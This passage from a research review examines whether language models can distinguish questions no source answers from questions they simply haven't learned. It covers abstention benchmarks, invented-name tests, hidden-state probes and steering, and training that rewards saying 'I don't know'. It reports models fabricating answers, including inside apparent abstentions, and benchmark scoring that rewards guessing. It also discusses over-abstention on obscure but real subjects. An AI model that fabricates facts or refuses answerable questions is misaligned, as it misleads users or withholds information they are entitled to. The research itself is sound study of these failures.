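GPT-4o mini refused nearly as many unanswerable questions as GPT-4, but it also refused almost twice as many answerable ones, so many of its refusals probably came from ignorance. The scoring can't separate these from refusals based on missing evidence, because it looks for keywords of denial, apology or abstention and counts "Nobody did both" the same as "I'm sorry, I'm not sure." In Chinese, the gap between GPT-4's refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions shrank from 63.3 points to 34.5, though GPT-4 passed slightly more of the fact questions.

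Tan and colleagues conclude that models have the relevant facts but often don't use them. They base this partly on a score that combines $R_\Delta$, the gap between the two refusal rates, with $K$, the share of fact tests passed:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-R_\Delta / K}}.$$

A model that can't tell the two kinds of question apart scores 50%, and one whose gap equals its pass rate scores only 73%, so GPT-4's 68.4% is better than it looks. Because the formula uses overall rates, it doesn't show whether the questions a model failed were ones whose facts it knew. A model can also pass a quarter of the single-question fact tests by guessing.

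The Llama 3 results support the conclusion better. The model passed 73% of the fact tests, yet its refusal rates differed by only 21 points. When Tan and colleagues supplied the relevant facts and broke the question into steps, the gap grew to 75 points. Some of that gain must come from the steps themselves, because they included a statement that there might be no answer.

Historical and legal questions often require a reader to combine known facts to see that no answer fits, so this ability matters there. But most of UAQFact's unanswerable questions call for "nobody" or "neither", which means that no answer exists, not that sources are silent. The Erfurt label also assumes that Wikidata lists every twin city.

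### Things that do not exist

The wording of a question about an invented name also gives no clue that the name is invented, because "What does X mean?" has the same form whether or not X is real. Jung and Gonen made 62,411 such names by recombining parts of real ones. For example, they blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule chemistry", and joined "Battle for" to "Wagner". Then they asked models whether each thing existed, or asked about its meaning, date or place as if it did. They counted any reply other than an abstention as a hallucination. The table gives the percentage of hallucinations on about 1,000 of these names.

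| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4 | 41.0 | 30.5 | 43.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8 | 37.0 | 7.0 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted only 6.3% of the terms when asked directly whether they existed, but explained the meaning of 41.6%. As with the invented film scenes, how a user asks can matter more than what the model would say if asked directly, so asking "does this exist?" first is an easy precaution. Llama's low figures are somewhat suspect, because the models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on common, real ones.

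Some abstentions also contained fabrications. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Qwen 3 8B replied that no such event seemed to be well documented, then described a plausible 2017 incident that never happened. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found false claims in 17.2% of them.

Stronger models have the same trouble in a multiple-choice exam. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol on the 1,373 questions of MetaMedQA, a medical test that includes the option "I don't know or cannot answer" in every question. That option was correct for 162 questions, 100 of them about an organ that does not exist. GPT-6 Sol chose it for 8.6% of the 162, although it answered 94.6% of the ordinary questions correctly. Jev, the probability model from the legal tests, chose it for 10.5%.

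The researchers had not warned either model that some questions might be unanswerable. In an earlier study, such a warning raised GPT-4o's rate from 3.7% to between 44% and 52%. The scoring is also strict. Jev chose "None of the above", arguably a fair reply, for 38 of the 100 questions about the invented organ, but it chose a substantive medical answer for 52.

But a question about an invented thing rests on a false premise. The town physician was real, or may have been, but perhaps nobody wrote down the name. A model could learn to reject "entermolecule chemistry" reliably and still be unable to tell which true details of the fourteenth century survive in writing.

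### Uncertainty that more knowledge would remove

Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the matter itself, as with a fair coin before the toss. More information can reduce only the first kind. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin et al., 2024) illustrates the difference with a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in..." has essentially one right continuation, so a model that is uncertain about it lacks knowledge. "Vänern is..." has many good continuations, so even a perfect model would be uncertain which comes next.

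The physician's lost name fits neither description well. Unlike a coin toss, the question has one true answer. But if no record survives, the uncertainty is just as irreducible for a model that learns only from text, even if it trains on every text in the world.

Ahdritz and colleagues tried to separate the two in practice by comparing a small model with a larger one from the same family. They measured uncertainty about the next token by entropy,

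$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to each possible token $t$. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits, and certainty gives 0. They selected places in new Wikipedia articles where the small model's entropy was, for example, between 2 and 3 bits. If the large model's entropy there was close to zero, they labelled the small model's uncertainty as reducible. If the large model was about as unsure, they labelled it irreducible.

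A simple classifier using the small model's internal activity could predict these labels well. For most pairs of models, it ranked a random reducible case above a random irreducible one more than 90% of the time when borderline cases were excluded. With those cases included, its accuracy was about 75% for one pair, where guessing would give 50%.

Another method needs no access to the model's internals. It adds a possible next word to the prompt as a hint and measures whether the model then repeats it. A model that lacks a fact, such as a date, should be more likely to repeat the hint than one choosing among many good phrasings. The method distinguished these two cases with 66–68% accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 60% for a 30-billion-parameter one, but did no better than a simple baseline for Pythia, another model family.

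Neither method would identify the physician's name as undocumented. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their irreducible class also contains facts that neither model has learned. If neither model had learned the contents of the 1911 booklet, the name in it would get the same label as a name that no document contains. An even larger model might have learned the name, and the label would then change even though the sources had not. The hint method would probably fail too, because a model that hasn't learned a name has little information to outweigh a suggested one, whether or not a record exists.

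Models also have trouble recognizing when evidence they can read is inconclusive. In PubMedQA, which asks whether a medical abstract supports answering "yes", "no" or "maybe", GPT-6 Sol recognized only 25.5% of the 55 inconclusive cases, according to Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho.

### Why scores for factual recall do not settle it

Developers now often report tests that score abstentions separately from errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced one with 6,000 difficult questions on subjects from law to software. One asks for the heat content of coal coke to one decimal place, where "24.8" is correct and "25" only partly correct. The models have no search tool, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. With $c$ correct answers, $p$ partly correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ abstentions, the main score is

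$$100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}.$$

The hallucination rate, $i/(p + i + a)$, is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get fully right.

In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero on Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience test, and a program that always abstained would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. By April 2026, the company's *AA-Omniscience* results page showed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in first place with 33. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, so later scores aren't directly comparable. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

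Models with similar scores can differ widely in how often they abstain or answer wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and scored 46, which implies that it answered about 22% wrongly and abstained or was partly correct on only about 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11%, together with its score, implies that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly, and abstained or was partly correct on 37%. Someone who can't check the answers would probably prefer Gemini's mix. The mix can also change between versions of one model. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 on such questions, gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and has a slightly lower net score.

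These are real gains in models' ability to recognize their own ignorance, but they can't show that a model recognizes when every source is silent, because all the questions in AA-Omniscience have documented answers, as do those in FiqhQA, a test on Islamic rulings. If a model doesn't know the heat content of coal coke and falsely replies that nobody has ever measured it, the grading rules probably treat the reply as an abstention, which carries no penalty.

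*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) deducts a point for a wrong answer and nothing for a reply without an answer. Its checks of the grader explicitly treated "unknown", "undocumented" and plain refusals as one class. This suits the paper's purpose of discouraging wrong answers, but a model trained on such a score gets no extra reward for choosing whichever of these replies is true.

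A test of open problems can reject a model's correct statement that no solution is known. *UQ* (2025) collects questions that nobody had solved, and because the test is meant to find solutions, one of its grading prompts rejects any reply that "just states that this is an open problem".

### A test with matched questions

A test of whether models can tell missing evidence from their own ignorance would need two sets of questions that differ only in whether a source has the answer. The first set would ask about facts that appear in only one or two documents, such as the names of physicians in small medieval towns. The second would ask the same thing about towns where specialists have searched the surviving records and found no name. The towns in both sets should come from the same period and region and appear about equally often in the model's training text, and the questions should have identical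 wording.

The scoring would have to record what each reply claims. Suppose each set has 500 questions, and a model correctly names 50 physicians and fabricates none. On the other 450 documented questions, it says "no record names him" 180 times and "I don't know" 270 times. On the 500 undocumented questions, it says "no record names him" 200 times and "I don't know" 300 times. The usual measures would rate this model excellent, because it abstained on every unanswerable question and never gave a wrong name. But when it gave no name, it said that no record named the physician 40% of the time, whether or not one did. That reply therefore gave the user no more information than "I don't know", and it was false in 180 of 380 cases.

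The undocumented questions should include both gaps that scholars have discussed in print and gaps that nobody has mentioned. A model that did well only on the discussed gaps would be repeating scholarship, which is useful but wouldn't help with the many gaps nobody has described. For those, a model answering from memory could at most reason from the type of source, for example that town accounts of the period usually named the people the town paid.

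It is hard to prove that a fact is undocumented, since even specialists can miss a source. Researchers could avoid this problem by training a small model on text they control completely. They could invent a thousand towns, name the town physician once for half of them and never for the rest, and keep everything else the same. They would then know for certain which names were missing from the training text, though the results might not carry over to large models trained on real text.

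No published study appears to have run this test. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) compares 100 questions that have answers with 100 that don't. The answerable ones are ordinary questions on subjects such as geography and history, while the others concern nonexistent people, fictional diseases, fabricated citations and the future. A model could tell many of the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones by topic, or by whether the name is familiar.

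Jung and Gonen come closest to testing whether models can tell missing evidence from their own ignorance. They compared invented names with rare real ones that appear at most 15 times in their collection of documents. Two human raters found the invented terms about as plausible and specific as the rare ones, though the invented events and places were less specific. Across 64 combinations of model, question and dataset, abstention rates on invented names correlated strongly with those on rare names (0.78), while the correlation with common names was much weaker (0.31). The mix of reasons models gave for abstaining, such as uncertainty or a suspected spelling mistake, typically differed by 9% between invented and rare names, and by over 40% between either group and common names.

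Jung and Gonen take this to mean that researchers can use invented names in place of rare ones. The correlation also suggests that these models respond similarly to things that don't exist and to real things that rarely appear in their training data. It doesn't prove this, because two rates can be correlated and still be very different. The comparison also covers only whether a thing exists, so it doesn't test questions about unrecorded facts, such as who the physician was in a real town that kept no record of one.

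## What a model's internal states show about unanswerable questions

When a model fails to name a town's physician, its reply can look the same whether no document names him or the model never learned the name. Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes while producing its reply. These contain a fairly clear signal when a supplied passage or problem lacks the information needed to answer, even in models that then invent an answer. Nobody has yet shown that they contain a separate signal for a fact that no source records.

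### Reading and changing a hidden state

A language model passes text through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token. This list is the token's hidden state, and the next layer works from it. Researchers often look at the hidden states of a prompt's last tokens, because these can reflect the whole question.

A linear probe is a simple formula for predicting something from a hidden state, such as whether a question is answerable. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and the average state was (4, 5) for unanswerable questions and (1, 1) for answerable ones. The difference, (3, 4), is a direction from answerable to unanswerable. Dividing it by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). To project a new question's state onto this direction, we multiply the matching numbers and add the results, so a state of (3, 2) scores $3 \times 0.6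 + 2 \times 0.8 = 3.4$. The two averages score 6.4 and 1.4. A probe with its threshold halfway between them, at 3.9, would classify the new question as answerable.

Steering changes the hidden state while the model is running. Adding twice the direction to (3, 2) gives (4.2, 3.6), which has a score of 5.4, and the model continues from the new state. Subtracting 3.4 times the direction instead brings the score to zero, which erases whatever information the state held along that direction.

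A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Steering can show that a direction affects the reply, but not what the direction normally represents, since steering that makes a model decline to answer could work in several ways.

### A signal that a passage lacks the answer

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory Unanswerablity*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested three now-obsolete models, Flan-T5, Flan-UL2 and OPT-IML. The models read passages from SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue and usually answered even when the passage didn't contain the answer. Their F1 scores for recognizing unanswerable questions ranged from 5.7 to 46.3. With the same prompts, probes trained on the models' hidden states for just 800 questions scored 75.5 to 90.4. In plots of these states, the unanswerable questions that a model had answered lay between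 the answerable questions and the unanswerable ones it had declined.

Other results also suggested that the models were close to abstaining. When Slobodkin and colleagues had the models keep several candidate replies instead of one, the lower-ranked replies often included an abstention. Mentioning in the prompt that a question might be unanswerable raised Flan-T5's score on Natural Questions from 5.7 to 85.6.

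Erasing the signal from Flan-UL2's hidden states lowered its score on SQuAD 2.0 from 50.1 to 31.2, so the model had apparently been using the signal to some extent. The erasure also did some unrelated damage, since the share of answerable questions the model got exactly right fell from 87.1% to 82.0%.

A probe trained on one dataset did worse on the others, so the signal may not be fully general. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for a direction that would transfer better across datasets. They prompted Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B to reply "unanswerable" if the passage was insufficient. In one example, the passage says that Norman architecture came before Early Gothic, and the question asks what came after Early Gothic.

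They calculated a direction $v$ and a score $\phi$ for each question much as in the example above:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{unanswerable}} - \bar{h}_{\text{answerable}}, \qquad \phi = h \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

where $h$ is the question's hidden state and a bar means an average. Every combination of layer and token position gives a different $v$. To choose among them, they added each one to the hidden states of a separate set of questions, and kept the one that most increased the model's probability of starting its reply with "unanswerable".

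The direction identified 83.6% of unanswerable questions for Llama and 81.9% for Gemma on the dataset it came from, slightly fewer than a trained classifier (87.0% and 86.4%). On other datasets, the classifier's rate dropped by 30.2% on average and the direction's by 7.4%. The classifier may have transferred poorly because it relied on quirks of its training questions. MuSiQue was an exception, where the classifier did better overall.

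The direction still needed a different threshold for each dataset. When the threshold was set using labelled examples from the new dataset, the direction performed within 2.6% of one made for that dataset. Someone using a model on a new kind of document would rarely have such examples.

When the direction was added at the highest strength tested, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting it gave rates of 19.4% and 2.0%. Steering therefore strongly affects whether a model abstains, but adding the direction doesn't help the model tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones. Since Lavi and colleagues chose the direction for its effect on the word "unanswerable", it may represent a tendency to decline as much as the absence of an answer.

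### Reasoning models and unsolvable problems

Reasoning models write out their working, so researchers can follow the signal as it develops. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models on mathematics problems with a flaw, such as an undefined operation $\otimes$. The prompt told the models to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable.

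The models failed in two ways. Some invented the missing information and answered. Others kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit, sometimes after writing that the problem lacked information.

To find out whether the models had recognized the flaw, Liu and colleagues interrupted the models' reasoning at several points and demanded an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where the model had run out of tokens, it replied "I don't know" at least once. Some of those replies could be chance, because there were many interruptions, so the researchers also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable. The explanations were often correct, but asking for one tells the model that there is a flaw, which makes the flaw much easier to find.

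Probes trained on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems gave evidence that doesn't depend on a leading question. They became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and for most models they classified over 80% of problems correctly by the end. But by then the model may have written that information was missing, and the probes could be detecting that statement.

A later paper, *Knowing When Not to Answer* by Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), helps to rule this out. It is separate from the study of image-reading models described earlier, which has the same main title. The later paper probed one of the same reasoning models at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On the same collection of problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.871. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a random unanswerable question a higher score than a random answerable one, so guessing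 gives 0.5.

When interrupted, the models had lower confidence in "I don't know" if they later failed than if they correctly abstained. The phrase "err knowingly" is therefore a little strong. The results fit a signal too weak to overcome the tendency to produce an answer.

Liu and colleagues used their probe to intervene in the model's reasoning. They ran it on the hidden states after each segment of reasoning, and when it classified the problem as unsolvable, software inserted an instruction to stop and reply "I don't know" if any step relied on missing information. The software could also end the reasoning early. The table shows results, in percent, for 284 unsolvable and 284 solvable problems.

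| Model | Abstained when unsolvable: before | After | Correct when solvable: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 | 60.9 | 62.0 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 | 73.9 | 69.7 | 67.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0 | 74.3 | 70.4 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 75.3 | 60.9 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 | 78.2 | 66.6 | 65.0 |

The probe and the inserted instruction both contributed. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B abstained on 41.6% of unsolvable problems when its own "I don't know" at an interruption, rather than the probe, triggered the instruction. It abstained on 43.5% with the probe and early stopping but no instruction.

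This probe was tested on the same kind of problem it was trained on. In a harder test, Kamiński and colleagues used a probe trained on other kinds of question to decide when four newer models should abstain. The probe improved on the models' normal behaviour, but a one-line instruction to abstain when necessary worked better in all four, by 5 to 9 percentage points. In the two models they examined more closely, the probe's threshold made it reject 94–99% of mathematics problems and none of the SQuAD questions.

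### Familiar names and the habit of declining

A question about a person comes with no passage, so the model has to rely on what it remembers. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions in a model's hidden states that indicate whether it recognizes a name. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Gemma 2, one feature was active for names the model could recall facts about, such as LeBron James, and another for names it couldn't, such as the made-up player Wilson Brown. The same two features distinguished the film *12 Angry Men* from the nonexistent *20 Angry Men*, and known songs and cities from unknown ones.

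Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smallest Gemma 2 model decline nearly all of 100 test questions, and it could make the model decline to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model produce made-up facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in larger models. Ferrando and colleagues found that the "unknown" feature worked partly by reducing attention to the name in later parts of the model, which interfered with recalling facts about that name.

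Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer by default. A group of connected features is active for any question and leads the model to reply that it has too little information. When the model recognizes a name, such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" features activate and suppress this default. The model doesn't recognize the name Michael Batkin, so those features stay inactive and it declines. When the researchers switched them on, the model consistently replied that Batkin played chess.

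The suppression can also happen by mistake. If Claude recognizes a name but has no other information about the person, the familiar name may still turn off the default, and the model then makes up a plausible answer.

This suggests that when the sources are silent, a model is more likely to invent an answer about a famous person than about an obscure one. Suppose no source records who taught Marco Polo to read. His name is very familiar, which should suppress the model's tendency to decline. Since it has no answer to recall, it is likely to invent one. Asked the same about an obscure Venetian merchant, it would probably decline. The table shows what would happen if familiarity alone decided whether a model answers.

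| Person | A source gives the detail | No source gives the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Famous | Answers, usually correctly | Answers with a fabrication |
| Obscure | Declines, though the answer exists | Declines |

This prediction is an inference, because neither study tested questions about unrecorded details of famous lives. Familiarity is probably not the only influence. A model can learn about a well-known gap, such as Polo's silence about the Great Wall, so the prediction applies mainly to gaps that nobody has discussed.

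Later work supports the part about familiarity. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) asked Gemma 4 12B five times about each of 42 well-known athletes, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The model declined all five times for 7 of the well-known athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 24 of the invented ones. The paper's measure of familiarity, taken from hidden states, also gave obscure and invented people similar scores. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), models almost never declined to describe widely recognized people but often declined to describe little-known ones, although some models never declined at all.

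If a model decided when to abstain by how familiar the subject was, it would withhold many answers that exist. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that this would lead to more abstentions about lesser-known people. These are often the people a researcher most wants to find in an archive.

### What else a probe might detect

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training questions, which may not be whether an answer exists. Kamiński and colleagues tested this by training a classifier whose only input was which words a question or problem contains. It had an AUROC of 0.94 on SelfAware and Known-Unknown Questions, the two tests of questions that nobody can answer, so a probe that does well on them may have learned little about which questions can be answered.

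Wording explains much less when the two versions of a question are nearly identical. The word classifier scored 0.24 on closely matched mathematics problems and 0.48 on MuSiQue, where only a supporting paragraph changes. Neither score is better than guessing. Probes did well on both, so they must have used something beyond wording.

Probes for unanswerable questions transferred between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue with an AUROC of 0.77–0.90 in six models. The shared signal might reflect a missing answer, but it might also reflect a mismatch between the question and the passage. MuSiQue's unanswerable version replaces a paragraph with a similar one from elsewhere, so the texts may no longer fit together. SQuAD 2.0 leaves the passage intact, but Yatskar found that many of its questions have false premises or combine names nonsensically. Passages with a single sentence deleted, paired with questions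 that still fit the rest, would help separate the two explanations.

Tense can also signal that a question is unanswerable, since many unanswerable questions are about the future. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) checked for this in the replies of a model trained to decline unknowable questions. The model answered 95.8% of 48 future-tense questions that had answers and declined all 54 present-tense questions that did not. It therefore wasn't just reacting to tense, though it may have been reacting to words such as "hidden" or "covered", which were common in the unknowable questions.

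Hidden states may also add little to what can be learned from the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicted whether a model's eventual answer would be correct. A probe on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a word-based classifier given the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the reply. But the probe did not beat every program given the same text, and a second language model trained for the task did better than the word-based classifier.

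Probes can also fail when the form of the question changes. Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on single questions, and these did badly in conversations where a user supplied the necessary details one message at a time, as a tenant describing a legal problem might. In 74–98% of conversations, depending on the model, the probe indicated too early, typically by one or two messages, that the model had enough information.

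### Whether silence and ignorance look different inside a model

Kamiński and colleagues come closest to comparing different reasons for a missing answer. They used two datasets for each of three reasons: the question omits something, the passage omits something, or nobody knows. Probes trained on one mathematics dataset worked well on the other, as did probes trained on one passage dataset and tested on the other. Probes trained on SelfAware, a "nobody knows" dataset, did little better than guessing on one set of mathematics problems (0.46–0.57), which at first suggests that "nobody knows" has its own signal.

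That difference did not hold up reliably. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the hidden states that word choice could predict, the SelfAware probes' scores rose above 0.65 on the same problems in three of the six models. Changing the layer or the passage dataset also removed the apparent separation in some models. They consider the matter unresolved. They did no steering, so their results don't show that any of these signals affects the replies.

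Lavi and colleagues found some overlap. They derived directions from questions about passages, and these directions had F1 scores of 71.3–78.7 on SelfAware after the researchers adjusted the threshold. On CREPE, a set of questions with false premises, the scores were only 59.1–61.9. But a direction that represents a general tendency to decline would also carry over to SelfAware, because its unanswerable questions call for declining.

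Ferrando and colleagues looked for features in a small Gemma model that were more active before wrong answers than before right ones. The best one predicted errors moderately well (AUROC 0.732). In ordinary text, it was most active on passages about undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. The model may therefore use one feature both for facts it is about to get wrong and for facts that nobody has made public. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from one feature in one small model.

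None of these studies, nor any other published work found up to November 2026, distinguishes questions that no source answers from questions whose answers the model hasn't learned. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) sets out a test of a related distinction. The test divides a model's errors by whether a correct answer appears among six replies to the same question, then checks whether the model's hidden states differ between the two groups. The paper cautions that these labels don't show whether the model knows the fact. They also don't show whether any source records it.

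For some questions, no probe of a model's hidden states could distinguish an answer that was never recorded from one recorded only in a source missing from the training data. If a 1911 booklet naming a town's physician was missing from that data, and nothing in the data reflected its contents, the model's parameters would be the same as if nobody had printed the booklet. The same question would then produce the same hidden states in both cases.

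A booklet in the training data might leave a faint trace in a model even if the model can't recall the physician's name. Researchers could look for such a trace in the small model proposed earlier, which would be trained on invented towns, by comparing its hidden states for towns with a named physician and towns without one.

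## Training models to say that there is no answer

Models often answer a question even when their hidden states contain a signal that the information is missing. Further training can make them abstain much more often, but what they learn depends on which abstentions the training rewards. Several of the best-known methods train only on questions that have answers.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so even an answer with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine of them score answers this way. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies from 1 to 10, and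 the grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair reply that contains a fabrication.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If an error costs $L$ points, guessing earns

$$p - (1-p)L$$

on average, which is more than zero only when $p > L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above confidence $t$, the test should therefore set $L = t/(1-t)$. For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The 2025 paper gives it as 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) A model that is 80% sure can expect $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points from answering, so it should answer. At 70% it can expect $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$ points, so it should abstain. Giving 0.75 points for every abstention, with no penalty for errors, leads to the same choices.

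Test scores affect models because developers use them to choose training data, methods and which versions to release. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question but got over three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, yet its accuracy was slightly lower. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. The researchers propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise abstain.

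Developers often train models to produce replies that people rate highly, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A plausible fabrication can then get a higher rating than an admission of ignorance.

Penalizing errors would make models more careful, but it would not teach them to recognize when the sources don't answer a question. To teach that, a test must include some questions that the sources don't answer, because otherwise it is never correct to say that they have no answer.

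### Relabelling what a model gets wrong

Researchers can also teach a model to abstain by example. They have the model answer questions with known answers, and they pair each question it gets wrong with "I don't know" instead of the correct answer. They then fine-tune the model, continuing its training on this smaller, specialized set of examples.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) developed an early method of this kind in *R-Tuning*. They tested a variant that replaces wrong answers, but their main version keeps the correct answer in every example and adds "I am sure" after it if the model had answered correctly, or "I am unsure" if it had not. After fine-tuning, the model answers a question and then completes a sentence about whether it is sure.

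The researchers measured how well the models' confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect. On exam subjects that the training had covered, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 68.9 after this training and 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. On subjects it had not covered, the scores were 77.4 and 67.4, respectively. However, a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than with ordinary fine-tuning on one set of unfamiliar facts (74.6 against 78.1).

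These labels record the model's errors, not whether the sources contain an answer. Suppose the training set asks for the town physician named in the 1911 booklet. A large model that has learned the name gets the label "I am sure", and a small one that hasn't gets "I am unsure", although the booklet is the same for both. If no document named the physician, the question could not be in the training set, because there would be no correct answer to compare with the model's. The labels are also an imperfect measure of what the model knows. On questions with four options, a model that knows nothing will guess correctly a quarter of the time, and each correct guess gets the label "I am sure".

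Another variant asks the model each question ten times, then adds the label "I am unsure" to the half of the questions with the least consistent answers. Sorting the questions this way doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so in principle it could include questions on which the sources are silent. But a model that fabricated the same name ten times would count as sure.

With retrieval, the label also depends on what the search returns. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies the method to models that receive retrieved passages, and trains them to decline questions they can't answer with those passages. A refusal may mean that the model failed to recall the fact, misread a passage or never received one containing the answer.

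Dividing questions into "known" and "unknown" can also cause over-abstention. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning*, argue that it makes models answer only when they are very certain, which wastes much of what they half know. Their alternative asks each question several times and uses two cut-offs. With cut-offs of 80% and 20%, for example, it would treat a question as follows:

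- **At least 80% right:** training favours the correct answer over both wrong answers and "I don't know".
- **Between 20% and 80%:** training favours the correct answer over the model's wrong ones.
- **Below 20%:** training favours "I don't know" over the model's wrong answers.

The model learns to say "I don't know" only to questions it nearly always gets wrong. Li and colleagues report that this training gave the highest rate of truthful replies among the methods they compared. But all the questions came from TriviaQA, so every "I don't know" in the training data was about a fact that some source records.

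### Three ways to reward abstention

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. For mathematics, the program usually gives 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else, so a reply that declines to answer gets 0.

Three studies tried other rewards. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, added unsolvable mathematics problems. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, used questions about who or what something was at a particular time. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* used ordinary solvable problems but gave partial credit, $c$, for abstaining.

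| Study | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstaining when there is an answer | Abstaining when there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Up to 2 | 0, or a little for shared words | 0 | 1 |
| *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* | 1 | 0 | $c$ (between 0 and 1) | No such questions |

Under Shi and colleagues' reward, a model that can't solve a solvable problem should guess, because "I don't know" gets no reward. Abstaining helps only when the problem lacks information, so the model has a reason to learn to recognize when information is missing. If abstaining always gets partial credit, a model should abstain whenever it is likely to fail, which gives it a reason to learn its own limits.

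### Unsolvable mathematics problems

Shi and colleagues first measured how the usual reward affects abstention. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before reinforcement learning and 8% afterwards. All four models they tested abstained less after this training, which fits the results of AbstentionBench.

Researchers made unsolvable training problems by having OpenAI's o3-mini alter competition problems, for example by deleting a condition. In one problem, someone writes a run of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one of them, and the solver has to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The altered version leaves out the run's starting number, which the original gives. A model trained with the usual reward assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A model trained with some unsolvable problems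 found that many runs would fit and replied "I don't know".

The table shows the effect, in percent, of replacing 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones. MATH-500 is a standard set of solvable problems.

| Model | Declined unanswerable problems: usual training | With 10% unsolvable | Correct on MATH-500: usual training | With 10% unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 81 | 70 | 70 |
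| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 | 85 | 72 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 79 | 43 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 | 4 | 70 | 70 |

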